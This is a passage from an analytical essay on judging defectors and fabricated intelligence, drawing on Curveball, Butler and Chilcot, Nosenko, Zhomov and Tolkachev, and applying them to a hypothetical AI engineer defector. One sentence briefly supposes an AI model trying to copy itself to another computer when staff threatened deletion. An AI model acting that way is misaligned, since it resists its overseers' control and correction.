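The notice failed because the DIA sent it as a separate message and left the original report in circulation. Nothing on the report showed that its source had been discredited. An analyst who found it in a database had to remember a notice from months before and recognise that the report came from the same man, which the text didn't always make clear. The DIA told the senators that it had meant the notice only to warn people. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February 2003 at which officials checked Powell's speech. He said nothing because he didn't realise that the passage came from the major.

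The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted* reports that Tenet admitted in a February 2004 speech that analysts had "missed a notice". The notice was 21 months old by then.

To be effective, a notice would have to trigger three other tasks. The agency that collected the reports would recall all of them or reissue each with the warning attached. It would then find the estimates and briefings that had used them and tell their readers. Finally, analysts would redo the judgement without the withdrawn material. In 2002 the agencies could not have completed the second task even if they had tried, because no system recorded which reports each briefing had used.

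The Senate's 2004 investigation found that analysts had thought the major's report crucial because it seemed to corroborate Curveball. The Commission judged that the INC's sources had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. These findings can both be right, because without the major, analysts would still have believed Curveball and could still have written "multiple sources", since two other single reports remained. A successful recall would have removed one false witness from Powell's speech but left the main problem, analysts' belief in Curveball, in place.

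Stopping a fabricator is much easier before anyone writes a report. Orton describes another source connected to the INC, who approached the CIA in early 2003 and claimed to be a nuclear engineer. He could not discuss advanced mathematics and described types of reactor that do not exist. When the questions got difficult, he kept going to the bathroom and coming back with new facts. On one visit he seemed to be reading notes. The DIA ended contact and issued no reports from him, so it had nothing to withdraw.

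### Britain's five main sources

Britain held two large inquiries into its own intelligence. In one, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a committee under Lord Butler re-examined the main Iraqi sources of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. MI6 had only five, plus a partner service's reports on germ production.

| Source | What Butler's committee found |
|---|---|
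| First | Authoritative on some subjects, but on others repeated what people in his circle were saying |
| Second | Passed on important claims from a sub-source, whose reporting was open to doubt |
| Third | MI6 had withdrawn the reports as unreliable |
| Fourth and fifth | Still considered reliable, and less worrying than the others about Iraq's weapons |
| Partner service | Seriously flawed reports on germ production |

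The two sources whose reports survived had made the least alarming claims. Five sources are too few to prove that alarming reports are generally worse, but ranking these reports by how urgent they sounded would have put the better ones at the bottom.

The third source produced the report with the glass containers. *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016), from Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, describes what happened. On 11 September 2002 MI6 issued a report from a new source, whose reliability it was still assessing, who said that Iraq had increased its production of chemical and biological agents. The next day the head of MI6, Sir Richard Dearlove, told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about it in person. A second report followed on 23 September, one day before the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons.

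In early October MI6 received questions about the glass containers mentioned in the second report. Chemical weapons do not normally use glass, but the villains' nerve agent in the 1996 film *The Rock* comes in glass beads. The resemblance gave MI6 good reason to question the source again, though it didn't prove that he was lying, since film-makers and weapons designers could have the same idea. By mid-February 2003, about five weeks before the invasion, MI6 had concluded that he had been lying for some time. It did not tell the prime minister's office, and it did not formally withdraw the reports until July.

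Blair heard the claim within a day from Dearlove, the head of MI6, but its withdrawal took about five months to become official. Chilcot's inquiry thought Dearlove's involvement had given extra weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated.

Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, the analytical branch of the Ministry of Defence, had doubts about how firmly the dossier described Iraq's production of chemical weapons. Their managers relied on the new report to settle the dispute, but MI6 had restricted it so tightly that the specialists could not read it. As in the CIA, officials used secret evidence to overrule the people best able to find fault with it. Butler's committee thought the specialists should have been allowed to see the report.

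The dossier also stated that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but did not explain that the intelligence seemed to refer to battlefield weapons, not missiles that could reach other countries. Butler's committee criticised the omission. A report that a state's AI can "plan military operations" could mislead in the same way if the engineer was talking about scheduling lorries.

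Checking a defector's oddest details against films would be worthwhile for AI too, although such details are more likely to appear in published research. Suppose the engineer describes a model that tried to copy itself to another computer when staff threatened to delete it. Companies have published experiments on such behaviour, so the engineer may have seen it in the laboratory or read about it.

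Withdrawals were also slow for institutional reasons. American investigators in Iraq concluded in October 2003 that Curveball had invented his story, but the CIA did not recall his reports until May 2004. Analysts told the Commission that managers worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and the White House. The CIA's inspector general gave more defensible reasons, including that managers wanted to question Curveball first and feared having to reverse themselves twice. Those would have been good reasons not to call him a fabricator in October, but they did not justify leaving his reports unmarked, because the CIA could have labelled them "under review" while it waited.

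### What the reforms require

The Commission made 74 recommendations. On 29 June 2005 the Bush Administration endorsed the aims of 70, set three aside for further study and rejected one, which is classified. The 70 included calls for common source-validation rules modelled on the CIA's, careful sourcing in finished assessments, and a way for analysts to find every assessment that relied on a report later changed or withdrawn. On the last of these, the Administration said only that analysts "should have access" to computer systems that could do this, and gave no date.

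The DIA had already started attaching its warnings to the reports themselves. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller source descriptions. The council that produces the national estimates began requiring the agencies that collected the reports to confirm their sources were reliable.

Two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, both issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turned much of this into standing rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for analysis. The first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including access, motivation, and possible bias or deception. Others require them to explain uncertainty and to separate evidence from their own assumptions. Directive 206 requires citations to the underlying reports and provides for a source summary statement, a short passage on the strengths and weaknesses of the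 evidence as a whole and on which sources matter most.

For the engineer's case, such a statement might read as follows:

> Our judgement that the site is training a very large model depends almost entirely on one engineer, whom we have interviewed four times. We would not make this judgement without the engineer's account. The engineer saw the chips but heard about the model's purpose from colleagues. A partner service has a similar report, which may come from the same person. Satellite images confirm that the building exists but don't show what it is used for.

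The last sentence is probably the most useful, because it shows the minister what would happen if the engineer turned out to be lying. A similar sentence about Curveball in October 2002 would have shown how little other evidence there was.

Whether analysts have followed the rules is partly a matter of opinion. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 raters score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on Directive 203. Even with training and practice, the raters disagreed so much that a single rater's score was unreliable. Averaging the scores of several raters gave good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report.

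A standard formula shows why averaging raters' scores helps. Reliability runs from 0, when a score depends entirely on who gave it, to 1, when it depends entirely on the report. If one rater's reliability were 0.4 (an invented figure), the average of three raters would have a reliability of (3 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67, and the average of fifteen would have 0.91. This works only if the raters make different mistakes. If three reviewers all read "credible" as "checked", their scores would agree, but averaging them would not correct the error.

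A report can also score highly for how it describes its sources and still reach the wrong conclusion. The experiment covered written reports, whereas a minister may hear about the engineer in a ten-minute briefing from an official who leaves out the source statement.

### What an AI company would need to know

The CIA briefings for AI companies that the Washington Post reported in December 2026 raise the same problems with a new kind of recipient. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as saying that the practice appears to break with a long-standing policy against giving foreign trade secrets to American firms. Two of the Post's sources said the briefings go to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and one of Elon Musk's firms. The briefings reportedly cover China's progress and which American technologies Chinese intelligence services are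 trying to obtain.

TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) adds that the CIA declined to comment and that Congress knows about the arrangement. It calls Musk's firm xAI, while Stan calls it SpaceXSI. All these articles repeat the Post's report, so a reader who has seen the story in three places is still relying on one newspaper and its three unnamed officials.

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China was "gravely concerned" and accused American intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets and treating competition as a security issue. Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026) also reports Mao's call for open AI development instead of a search for "absolute advantage and technological monopoly". We cannot tell from Mao's reply whether the CIA's information on Chinese AI is right.

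It is unclear how the briefings fit American rules. Under an order President Joe Biden issued in 2022, helping American companies compete is not a legitimate reason to collect foreign trade secrets. The order concerns electronic surveillance, so it may not cover what a defector says in an interview. A state's secret AI programme also differs from a private firm's secrets, although the ministry in the engineer's story might well have hired a private firm to do the work. The CIA would not tell the Post how it reconciles the briefings with the order.

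Suppose an AI company hears in such a briefing that China is secretly training a very large model. The claim could justify things the company already wanted, such as a faster release, a government contract or lighter regulation, so the company has less reason than most recipients to ask whether it is true. If its executives repeat the claim to Congress, they can add that they aren't allowed to discuss the evidence. Sceptics would then be unable to examine that evidence, as Britain's defence analysts were.

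At a minimum, the company should know how many original sources there are, whether any of them saw the training firsthand, and whether the claim concerns chips, intentions or a working system. It should also ask whether part of the story came from the AI industry. If a rival company's guess about China reached the CIA and came back in a briefing, the executives would be hearing their own industry's speculation presented as secret intelligence.

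The CIA has good reasons to withhold some of this. TechSpot notes that when American agencies brief companies about cyber threats, they often hide where the intelligence came from. A phrase such as "an engineer at the site" could get the source arrested if it leaked while they still worked there. The danger is smaller when the engineer has already defected and the ministry knows it, though relatives at home may still be at risk. Even when the source still works there, the CIA could say that a claim depends on one human source without giving the person's job or workplace. That would protect the source fairly well and still keep the company from thinking there are several.

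The companies' researchers could also help the CIA, since they understand large training runs better than most case officers do. But if a researcher tells the CIA that the engineer's account is plausible, the agency should record that as a technical opinion, not as a second source. Otherwise the mistake over the word "credible" would happen again.

Withdrawing a report would be harder than it was in 2002. The CIA can attach a warning to a file in its own database, but the executives may have only memories of a conversation, and they may have ordered chips or shortened safety testing because of that conversation before the correction arrived. The CIA would have to keep a list of everyone it briefed on the engineer's claim, and each company would have to record which decisions relied on the claim.

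## Deliberate deception by a foreign service

Curveball invented his story on his own, and a personnel file and some travel records eventually exposed him. The same checks would not expose a source who really held the job he claimed but was controlled by a foreign service.

### How a controlled source works

The service needs someone the rival will believe. According to NCISA History's *NCIS Double Agent Operations* (2019), finding the right person was the first and most important task when US Navy investigators and the FBI set up a double-agent operation against East German intelligence. A good candidate has access to something the rival wants and can keep up an act for years.

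The service then gives its agent true material, which officers call feed, to hand to the rival. Once the rival has checked enough of it to trust the agent, the service adds the falsehood and watches what happens. The rival's questions are valuable to the service even if the agent never lies, because they reveal what the rival already knows and what worries it.

Good feed is scarce because somebody has to approve giving real secrets to an enemy. Orleans (2025) writes in *Beautiful in Another Context* that officers of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, feared that a superior might later decide they had given away too much and punish them. They also worried that an agent with valuable knowledge might really defect.

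A planted defector is in the hands of the people they are supposed to deceive, and may decide to tell them everything. That risk to the ministry should slightly reassure a service that has the engineer in a safehouse. A planted source who stays at the institute and sends out reports is less of a risk to the ministry, so that arrangement deserves more suspicion.

A controlled source may know the private facts about the institute that fabricators tend to get wrong, but become vague about anything that would hurt the service in charge. If the engineer can name everyone at the Monday meeting but never quite remembers which foreign firms supplied the chips, he or she is unlikely to be a fabricator but may be under the service's control. An honest engineer might also not know the firms, having never dealt with suppliers.

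### Operation SHOCKER

In 1959 the FBI knew that an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, played volleyball on Thursday evenings at a YMCA near the White House. The FBI arranged for an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to join in. After six months the officer invited Cassidy to dinner, and for two decades Cassidy passed the GRU secret documents that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved for release. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered the operation, describes it in C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000). Wise thinks the operation worked because the GRU believed it had found Cassidy itself, and that it would have examined a volunteer at the embassy much more carefully.

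From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal, near Baltimore, where the army developed nerve agents. His job included filing the documents, so he had genuine access to them. Scientists there had made a very deadly agent, which the planners called GJ, but it was too unstable to store in a weapon. The Joint Chiefs approved giving the formula to the GRU. According to Wise's sources, the aim was to make Soviet chemists waste time and money trying to produce a usable version.

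Almost everything the Soviets were told about GJ was true. The formula was real and the substance was lethal, so a Soviet laboratory that tested it would have confirmed both points. The false part was the suggestion that the Americans could turn it into a weapon. An AI training method could mislead a rival in the same way if it worked in small experiments but failed in large ones.

Retellings of the case differ on whether it hindered or helped Soviet research. In one version, the Soviets wasted years on GJ. In the other, the deception convinced them that the Americans were ahead and helped lead to Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Wise describes as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. Public evidence doesn't establish either version. The Soviet Union already had a large nerve-agent programme and might have developed Novichok anyway. The US Army first told Wise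 that it had no record of the operation, then found the file and refused to release it.

The counterintelligence gains are clearer. According to Wise, the FBI identified all ten people whom Soviet intelligence sent to work on the case. When the army moved Cassidy to Florida, where Soviet embassy staff could not follow him, an agent the FBI had not known about came to collect his documents.

### Why a state might plant a story about AI

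A state might exaggerate its AI programme to deter an attack, impress allies or push a rival into wasting money. It might instead have an engineer report that the programme has failed, hoping that other governments will relax their export controls. Or it might admit that the programme exists but lie about its location, so that foreign satellites watch the wrong site. Either an alarming report or a reassuring one could therefore be planted.

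The deceiver could also be a third country that wants two others to quarrel. In the Iraqi case, the major whose account was fabricated came through an exile group rather than the Iraqi government. An analyst who asks only what the engineer's own government would gain may miss a deception by someone else.

Exaggeration could easily backfire. When Altman claimed in 2017 that China had an AGI project, he also asked for billions of dollars in public money. A government that planted a similar story to look strong might persuade its rival to spend the money, and then face a better-funded competitor.

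### The Chinese walk-in of 1995

In 1995 a Chinese official unexpectedly gave American diplomats, apparently in Taiwan, papers with secret details of American nuclear warheads and offered to spy for the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* reports that a Chinese document from 1988 included top-secret information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 1996 the CIA concluded that the official was working for China's Ministry of State Security.

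The warhead details could still be true despite the CIA's conclusion. American weapons designers could compare them with their own designs, which is about the best check an intelligence service could hope for. Similarly, if the engineer brought out details of an American company's unreleased model, the company could confirm them within hours. That would be good evidence that somebody had obtained its secrets, but not that the engineer was acting freely or that the ministry had built anything with them.

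American officials struggled to keep these questions apart. The Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview* reproduces a congressional committee's finding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapon. It was harder to establish who had leaked the information and how much it had helped China. One official told the Los Angeles Times that the W-88 information in the document could have come from "thousands of places" in the government.

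Weapons experts assembled by the US Department of Energy had already examined the evidence in 1995. *The Predicate*, a heavily redacted chapter of a later Justice Department review, reports that they believed the loss of secrets had helped China, but that China might have made its advances by itself. The Energy Department's intelligence office gave the FBI a different account and never passed on the experts' two-page summary. As a result, the FBI spent years "investigating the wrong crime". It concentrated on the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, although the leak could just as well have come from many other places. The FBI's field investigators did not receive the walk-in's document until 1999.

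Nobody outside China seems to know why its service would reveal that it had the material. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* says that only China's top officials know the reason, and suggests that the decision may have been a colossal misjudgment. Beijing may have wanted to show what it knew or to start a damaging hunt for spies in American laboratories, or it may have chosen the documents carelessly. The lack of an obvious motive made the CIA's conclusion harder to understand but was not good evidence that the official was genuine.

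### Nosenko's imprisonment

The CIA had made the opposite mistake thirty years earlier. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, first met the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964, about ten weeks after President John F. Kennedy was assassinated. He said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union. His claim that the KGB had never recruited Oswald was very convenient for Moscow.

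Another KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had already warned the CIA that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. Nosenko contradicted Golitsyn, and he also lied about his rank and invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow. The CIA locked Nosenko up in April 1964 and held him for more than three years, partly in a windowless concrete cell built for the purpose. In 1968 an internal review accepted that he was genuine, and the CIA later employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, one of his original case officers, still argued in a 2007 book that Nosenko was a plant.

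His accusers also misjudged what he had to offer. A CIA memo of March 1964 described the intelligence he produced as "practically nil" and treated this as grounds for suspicion. An internal rebuttal called that wrong and pointed out that only three people in the clandestine service had the background to make the comparison. Nobody had consulted them. A defecting AI engineer could be treated the same way if officers who don't understand the material decide it is thin.

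The affair's wider damage is uncertain. The CIA review found that it had hurt the recruitment of Soviet sources, but there was no time to study this in depth, and the people consulted disagreed.

### Five tests that gave different answers

Richards Heuer, who devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, later examined why intelligent people had disagreed for so long about Nosenko. In *Nosenko*, Heuer (1987) identified five ways of judging whether a source is part of a deception.

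| Test | What it asks | What it suggested about Nosenko | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Would the rival gain from deceiving us? | A plant: he cleared Moscow over Oswald | Analysts can imagine a motive for almost any source |
| Anomalies | Does the account contain contradictions? | A plant: he lied about his rank and the telegram | Genuine defectors also lie and forget |
| Litmus test | Does the source agree with one we trust? | A plant: he contradicted Golitsyn | The trusted source may be wrong |
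| Cost accounting | What did the rival lose through this source? | Genuine: he exposed Soviet agents | The rival may have lost it already |
| Prediction | What should happen later if the source is a plant? | Genuine: later KGB defectors supported him | The answer may take years |

Heuer observes that the two camps in the Nosenko dispute used different tests and largely ignored each other's arguments. Nosenko's supporters pointed to the espionage cases the FBI had developed from his information. Those who believed in a Soviet master plot took valuable information only as a sign of how large the coming deception must be. Neither side could persuade the other by adding more of its preferred evidence.

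Heuer thought that analysts had reached their conclusions too quickly, and that the cost and prediction tests could have shown Nosenko to be genuine. He recommended using all five tests, which is sensible, but they don't deserve equal weight. A service that weighted them equally would have judged Nosenko a fake by three tests to two. The first three can make an honest defector look guilty, because honest defectors often bring news that suits somebody, contradict themselves and disagree with earlier sources.

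Concerns about promotion also affected the argument. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer considered retiring in 1975, partly because he feared that his position on Nosenko would prevent further promotion in operations. Officers who expect a view to hurt their chances of promotion may keep it to themselves, which would make agreement among officers look stronger than it is.

### When every fact seems to prove deception

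Nothing the engineer could say or do would count against the theory that the engineer is a plant. A believer in the plot can call false information disinformation and true information feed, meaning accurate material released to build the engineer's credibility. If a second defector supports the engineer, the believer can conclude that the second defector is a plant as well.

This is inconsistent with the rules of probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer is a plant. A genuine engineer's next checkable statement would be true 90 per cent of the time, and a planted engineer's 70 per cent of the time, because plants deliver a lot of true information (feed).

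| The next statement turns out to be | If genuine | If planted | Probability of a plant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 70% | 44% |
| False | 10% | 30% | 75% |

A true statement slightly lowers the suspicion that the defector is a plant, and a false one raises it a lot. The analyst can choose other percentages, but none would make both results raise suspicion. If a plant is more likely than a genuine engineer to say something true, the plant must be less likely to say something false. An analyst who would grow more suspicious whether the statement proved true or false has made an error, however cunning the rival is.

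Feed makes true statements weaker evidence. If a plant would also tell the truth 90 per cent of the time, a true statement would leave the probability that the defector is genuine at 50 per cent, but it would still not be evidence of a plot. The analyst would have to look for evidence of another kind. As after a failed search, the analyst should write down, before the next interview, something that a genuine engineer would probably provide and a plant probably would not.

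### How the KGB exploited a reassuring rule

After Angleton left in 1974, the CIA overcorrected. Case officer Burton Gerber had reviewed the Soviet sources condemned as plants and concluded in 1971 that most had probably been genuine. He also found no case in which the KGB had used one of its own staff officers as bait. Orleans describes how this finding about past cases became an informal rule that the KGB would never do so.

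In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the CIA's Soviet division, began selling the KGB the names of the CIA's Soviet agents. As the agents disappeared, the KGB needed an explanation that would stop the CIA looking for a traitor. Ames knew the rule about staff officers and probably told the KGB about it. In May 1987, on the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad, a KGB staff officer named Aleksandr Zhomov slipped documents to the CIA's Moscow station chief. The CIA codenamed him GTPROLOGUE.

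Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, so he had plausible access to what the CIA wanted to know. He warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers, and they appeared over the following months. He then supplied a complete and accurate list of the lost agents, but falsely claimed that brilliant KGB surveillance and poor CIA methods had exposed them all.

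The secrets Zhomov passed to the CIA seemed valuable, but the KGB lost very little by giving them up. The KGB had already arrested the agents on the list, and it had sent the false volunteers so that Zhomov could expose them. A CIA officer who only counted secrets would have been impressed. Heuer's cost test would have worked better if the officer had asked what the KGB lost that it still valued. According to Orleans, after the early deliveries Zhomov never again provided anything certain to hurt the KGB.

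The CIA had other warnings. Zhomov dictated how and when they communicated, which ruled out long interviews. Some CIA managers resisted asking him hard questions in case it made him angry, and he gave vague answers to the questions he did receive. He said he was saving his best information until he reached America, but never asked when he could leave. In 1989 a real defector, Sergey Papushin, recognised his photograph and described him as happily married, although Zhomov had given a failing marriage as one reason for spying.

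None of this settled the matter, since a real spy in Moscow would also have had to avoid long meetings. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were holding informal votes after each exchange, and a majority thought he was genuine only about half the time. The CIA offered to smuggle him out through Estonia to Finland in July, and he accepted the false passport but did not appear. The Americans later saw him working openly with the team that was following them.

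The offer was a good test because a genuine spy who wanted to leave had every reason to accept it, whereas the KGB would want to keep a plant at home. But it came three years late. In the meantime, to protect Zhomov, the CIA had treated the false volunteers as real, which took up most of the Moscow station's time. Believing a plant can also lead a service to reject honest sources, and some of Zhomov's reports had apparently led the CIA to discard information from a genuine Russian volunteer.

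An AI engineer who stays at the institute would present a similar problem. If the service assumes that no state would risk a top researcher as bait, it should remember that this assumption is based only on the plants it has caught.

### Reports that reached the president without a warning

Ames's betrayal also let Moscow send information through agents it had caught and turned. CIA rules allowed officers to circulate such material if they clearly marked its doubtful origin. John Deutch, then the CIA's director, said in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) that readers had not been told when sensitive reports came from agents whom the CIA knew or suspected to be under Soviet or Russian control.

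According to Deutch's figures, given in Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA had sent out 35 reports without properly disclosing that they came from double agents, and another 60 from agents it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. The month before, Senator Arlen Specter had put the number sent to presidents at eleven, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995).

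The officers responsible reportedly thought they had screened out the disinformation, and feared that a warning would make readers ignore valuable material. Much of the material may indeed have been true. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said there was no evidence of "bogus" information, and that Moscow had passed genuine material to build up its agents' credibility. Time's *The CIA* described a mixture of real and bogus information from at least six double agents.

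Even true reports can mislead if a rival has selected them. The damage assessment concluded that Moscow wanted to look like a superpower with strong military research at a time when its power and its research were both in decline. It could have done this by passing on accurate reports of successful weapons and leaving out the failures. Likewise, an AI engineer could truthfully describe three impressive training runs, and the ministry could have hidden the seven that failed from the engineer. Checking each statement would not reveal the omission, so the service should also ask what the engineer would have expected to see but didn't.

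Specter initially claimed the reports had caused the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars. A Pentagon review found no weapons purchase that was due to the tainted reports alone. Deutch said their effect had ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin". The case is therefore better evidence that reports from controlled sources can reach the top of a government without being marked as suspect than that they can redirect a large budget.

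Benjamin Fischer, formerly the CIA's chief historian, counts nearly 100 false recruits in East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union, according to History News Network's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. Controlled sources were therefore common, but without knowing what share of all recruits they were, nobody can use the count to estimate how likely the next volunteer is to be a plant.

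### Tests for a planted engineer

The most useful evidence is a fact that the ministry would badly want to keep secret, such as the front companies still buying its chips, an agent inside a foreign laboratory, or a current weakness in its security. If a genuine engineer would reveal something this damaging 40 per cent of the time and a planted one 4 per cent, the genuine engineer would be ten times as likely to reveal it. The revelation would then raise the probability that the engineer was genuine from 50 to 91 per cent. Both percentages for revealing the secret are guesses, but the evidence would still be useful if the true ratio were well below ten.

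AI secrets make it harder to judge how much a government loses by revealing them. A warhead design can stay sensitive for decades, but a training method that is valuable in January may be in a published paper by June. A ministry that expects this can give the method away in May and lose little. The service assessing the engineer's claims should therefore ask technical experts what the secret was worth on the day the engineer revealed it, and how long it was likely to stay secret.

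The ministry would also find it hard to fake evidence from channels it doesn't control, such as satellite images archived before the engineer defected, a foreign manufacturer's sales records and the border records of friendly countries. A state tender or an intercepted call between two officials is weaker evidence, because the ministry could have written the tender or staged the call. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, regards a source inside the rival's own service as the surest warning, and Papushin, who identified Zhomov, came from that service. Few services are likely to have such a source inside a secret AI programme.

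The accused state's reaction can help show whether a defector is genuine if it damages the state's own interests. When Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages that it had hidden for years. It would have made no sense to give up so much just to make a false defector look real. An angry statement or a manager's dismissal does the state much less harm, so it is weaker evidence. If a ministry shuts down a working cluster for two months after an engineer defects, that is fairly good evidence that the engineer knew something important. If it does nothing, it may be unworried, or it may not want to confirm the story.

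Asking who gains is the weakest of these tests on its own, as Nosenko's case showed, but it is more useful for choosing what to check. If the report would mainly help people who want a larger AI budget, the service should look hardest at the evidence that the programme is ahead. If it would help those who want to lift export controls, the service should look hardest at the claim that the programme has failed.

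### Forged evidence made with AI

Good forgeries used to suggest that a state was involved, but as Mulligan points out, anyone can now make them with generative AI. Expertly forged blueprints are therefore no longer much evidence of a hostile service, and an investigator who discovers the forgery still has to work out whether the engineer acted alone.

Language models also make a long deception possible with less talent. Mulligan thinks few people have the intelligence and storytelling skill to adopt a false persona, keep supplying reports and survive vetting. A model can keep the backstory consistent and produce new material indefinitely. How often this happens is unknown, but trying has plainly become easier, and more false reports would make each unverified report weaker evidence.

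States can use the same tools on a larger scale. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its important telephone calls by generating ten fake calls for every real one, so that only one in eleven intercepted calls is genuine. A human source might know which calls were real, and Mulligan concludes that such sources will become more important for confirming what technical methods collect.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how reliable the source is. Out of 110 intercepted calls, 10 would be real and 100 would be fake. A source who judged 90 per cent of them correctly would accept 9 real calls and 10 fakes, so 47 per cent of the accepted calls would be real. That is much better than the 9 per cent among all the intercepted calls, but an accepted call would still be slightly more likely to be fake than real. If the country also controlled the source, it could have the source confirm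 its fakes. The calls and the source would then seem to support each other, although both came from the same office.

Mulligan also recommends meeting sources in person, because a message delivered without electronics is less likely to come from an impostor. A meeting establishes who is speaking, but the person can still lie. Meeting in person also lets the service ask unexpected questions over several days, when the engineer has no AI model to consult.

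Evidence is harder to fake if other people created and kept it before the engineer appeared. A forger can produce a perfect invoice for 54,000 chips but can't easily add the sale to a foreign manufacturer's books, put the building into last year's satellite archive, or make a former classmate remember someone they never met. Physical objects help too, because a chip's serial number has to match the manufacturer's records. A working AI model would be hard to fake if it could do something that no available model could, but investigators would still need to check where it came from.

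## When to act before verification is complete

Checking the engineer's claim thoroughly could take months, and the information may go out of date before the checks end. Meanwhile, the service has to decide whether to protect the engineer, whether to believe the claim and whether to recommend acting on it. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. Granting asylum doesn't commit the service to believing the claim, and believing it doesn't commit the service to drastic action. The service can protect the engineer today and stay undecided about the training site for six months.

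### Protecting a source the service may not believe

Refugee law already allows states to protect defectors before verifying their claims. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an applicant needs a well-founded fear of persecution. An engineer who has told foreigners about a secret institute probably has one, even if they invented part of their account. Scher and colleagues have drafted an AI treaty whose members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They think the convention may need an amendment to ensure that reporting on AI qualifies someone for refugee status.

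The United States has also created special immigration routes for defectors. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed up to 100 a year to settle with their immediate families if this served national security or intelligence work. In 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. These routes depend on how useful the person seems, so protection depends more on whether officials believe the person's claims than it does under refugee law.

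The main danger of sheltering an engineer before verifying their claims is that they may be a plant, who would then be living in the country they are deceiving. Keeping the engineer away from secret work limits that danger, and the remaining cost is mostly housing and guards.

### Two years to meet Tolkachev

Protection is harder to arrange for a volunteer who is still in their own country, because the service has to make contact first. In January 1977 Adolf Tolkachev, a Russian radar designer at a military research institute, approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station and left a note on the chief's car seat asking for a meeting. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, uses the CIA's files to explain why the agency took almost two years to meet him.

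Headquarters told the Moscow chief not to reply. The KGB often used false volunteers to expose CIA officers, the note gave no name or job, and the incoming secretary of state was about to visit Moscow. Tolkachev tried twice more in February, and in May he banged on the chief's car. In December he sent two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. A new Moscow chief, Gardner Hathaway, wanted to answer, but headquarters refused again in January 1978. Its experts found the pages very interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which was apparently the standard for risking a meeting.

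That standard resembles Heuer's cost test, but it suits a first letter poorly, because a sensible volunteer would not give his best secrets to a stranger. Tolkachev complained of a vicious circle in which he was afraid to identify himself on paper and the CIA was afraid to meet someone it couldn't identify. In February he wrote down all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding pieces of plywood that showed the other two while Hathaway's wife drove past. On 1 March he gave his name and 11 pages of notes, and said he would give up if nobody answered.

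A case officer telephoned Tolkachev four days later. Headquarters still chose to test him from a distance, so in August the CIA left him materials for writing letters in invisible ink. The intelligence in his three letters convinced senior managers, and an officer met him on New Year's Day 1979. Secret letters were a good way to learn more without exposing an officer, but they shifted the risk to Tolkachev. Someone, presumably the Soviet authorities, had opened all three without noticing the hidden writing.

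American military specialists later estimated that his information had saved the United States up to five years of research and development. He was arrested in June 1985, eight and a half years after his first approach, and the delay had taken up nearly two of those years. Refusing the first, anonymous note was reasonable. Refusing after the December letter is harder to defend, although the CIA's later experience with Zhomov shows what it was afraid of.

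We know about this delay because Tolkachev persisted. If a genuine volunteer had given up after the second refusal, or headquarters had rightly ignored a plant, there would have been no success or scandal to draw attention to the case, so Tolkachev's case can't show how often caution was a mistake.

### Mitrokhin's second choice

Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist for the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, spent 12 years secretly taking notes on its files. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), he walked into the British embassy in a Baltic capital on 24 March 1992, after offering his material to the Americans without success. The Guardian's *KGB defector turned to Britain only after US rejected him several times* (2025) reports that the Americans turned him away more than once.

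The British embassy invited him back without having to decide whether he was telling the truth. This first step required little more than a second appointment and a trip for the interviewers. On 9 April, a team from MI6 received ten envelopes containing over 2,000 typed pages, apparently drawn from KGB files. The foreign secretary heard about him on 1 May and later that year approved an operation to bring him and his family to Britain.

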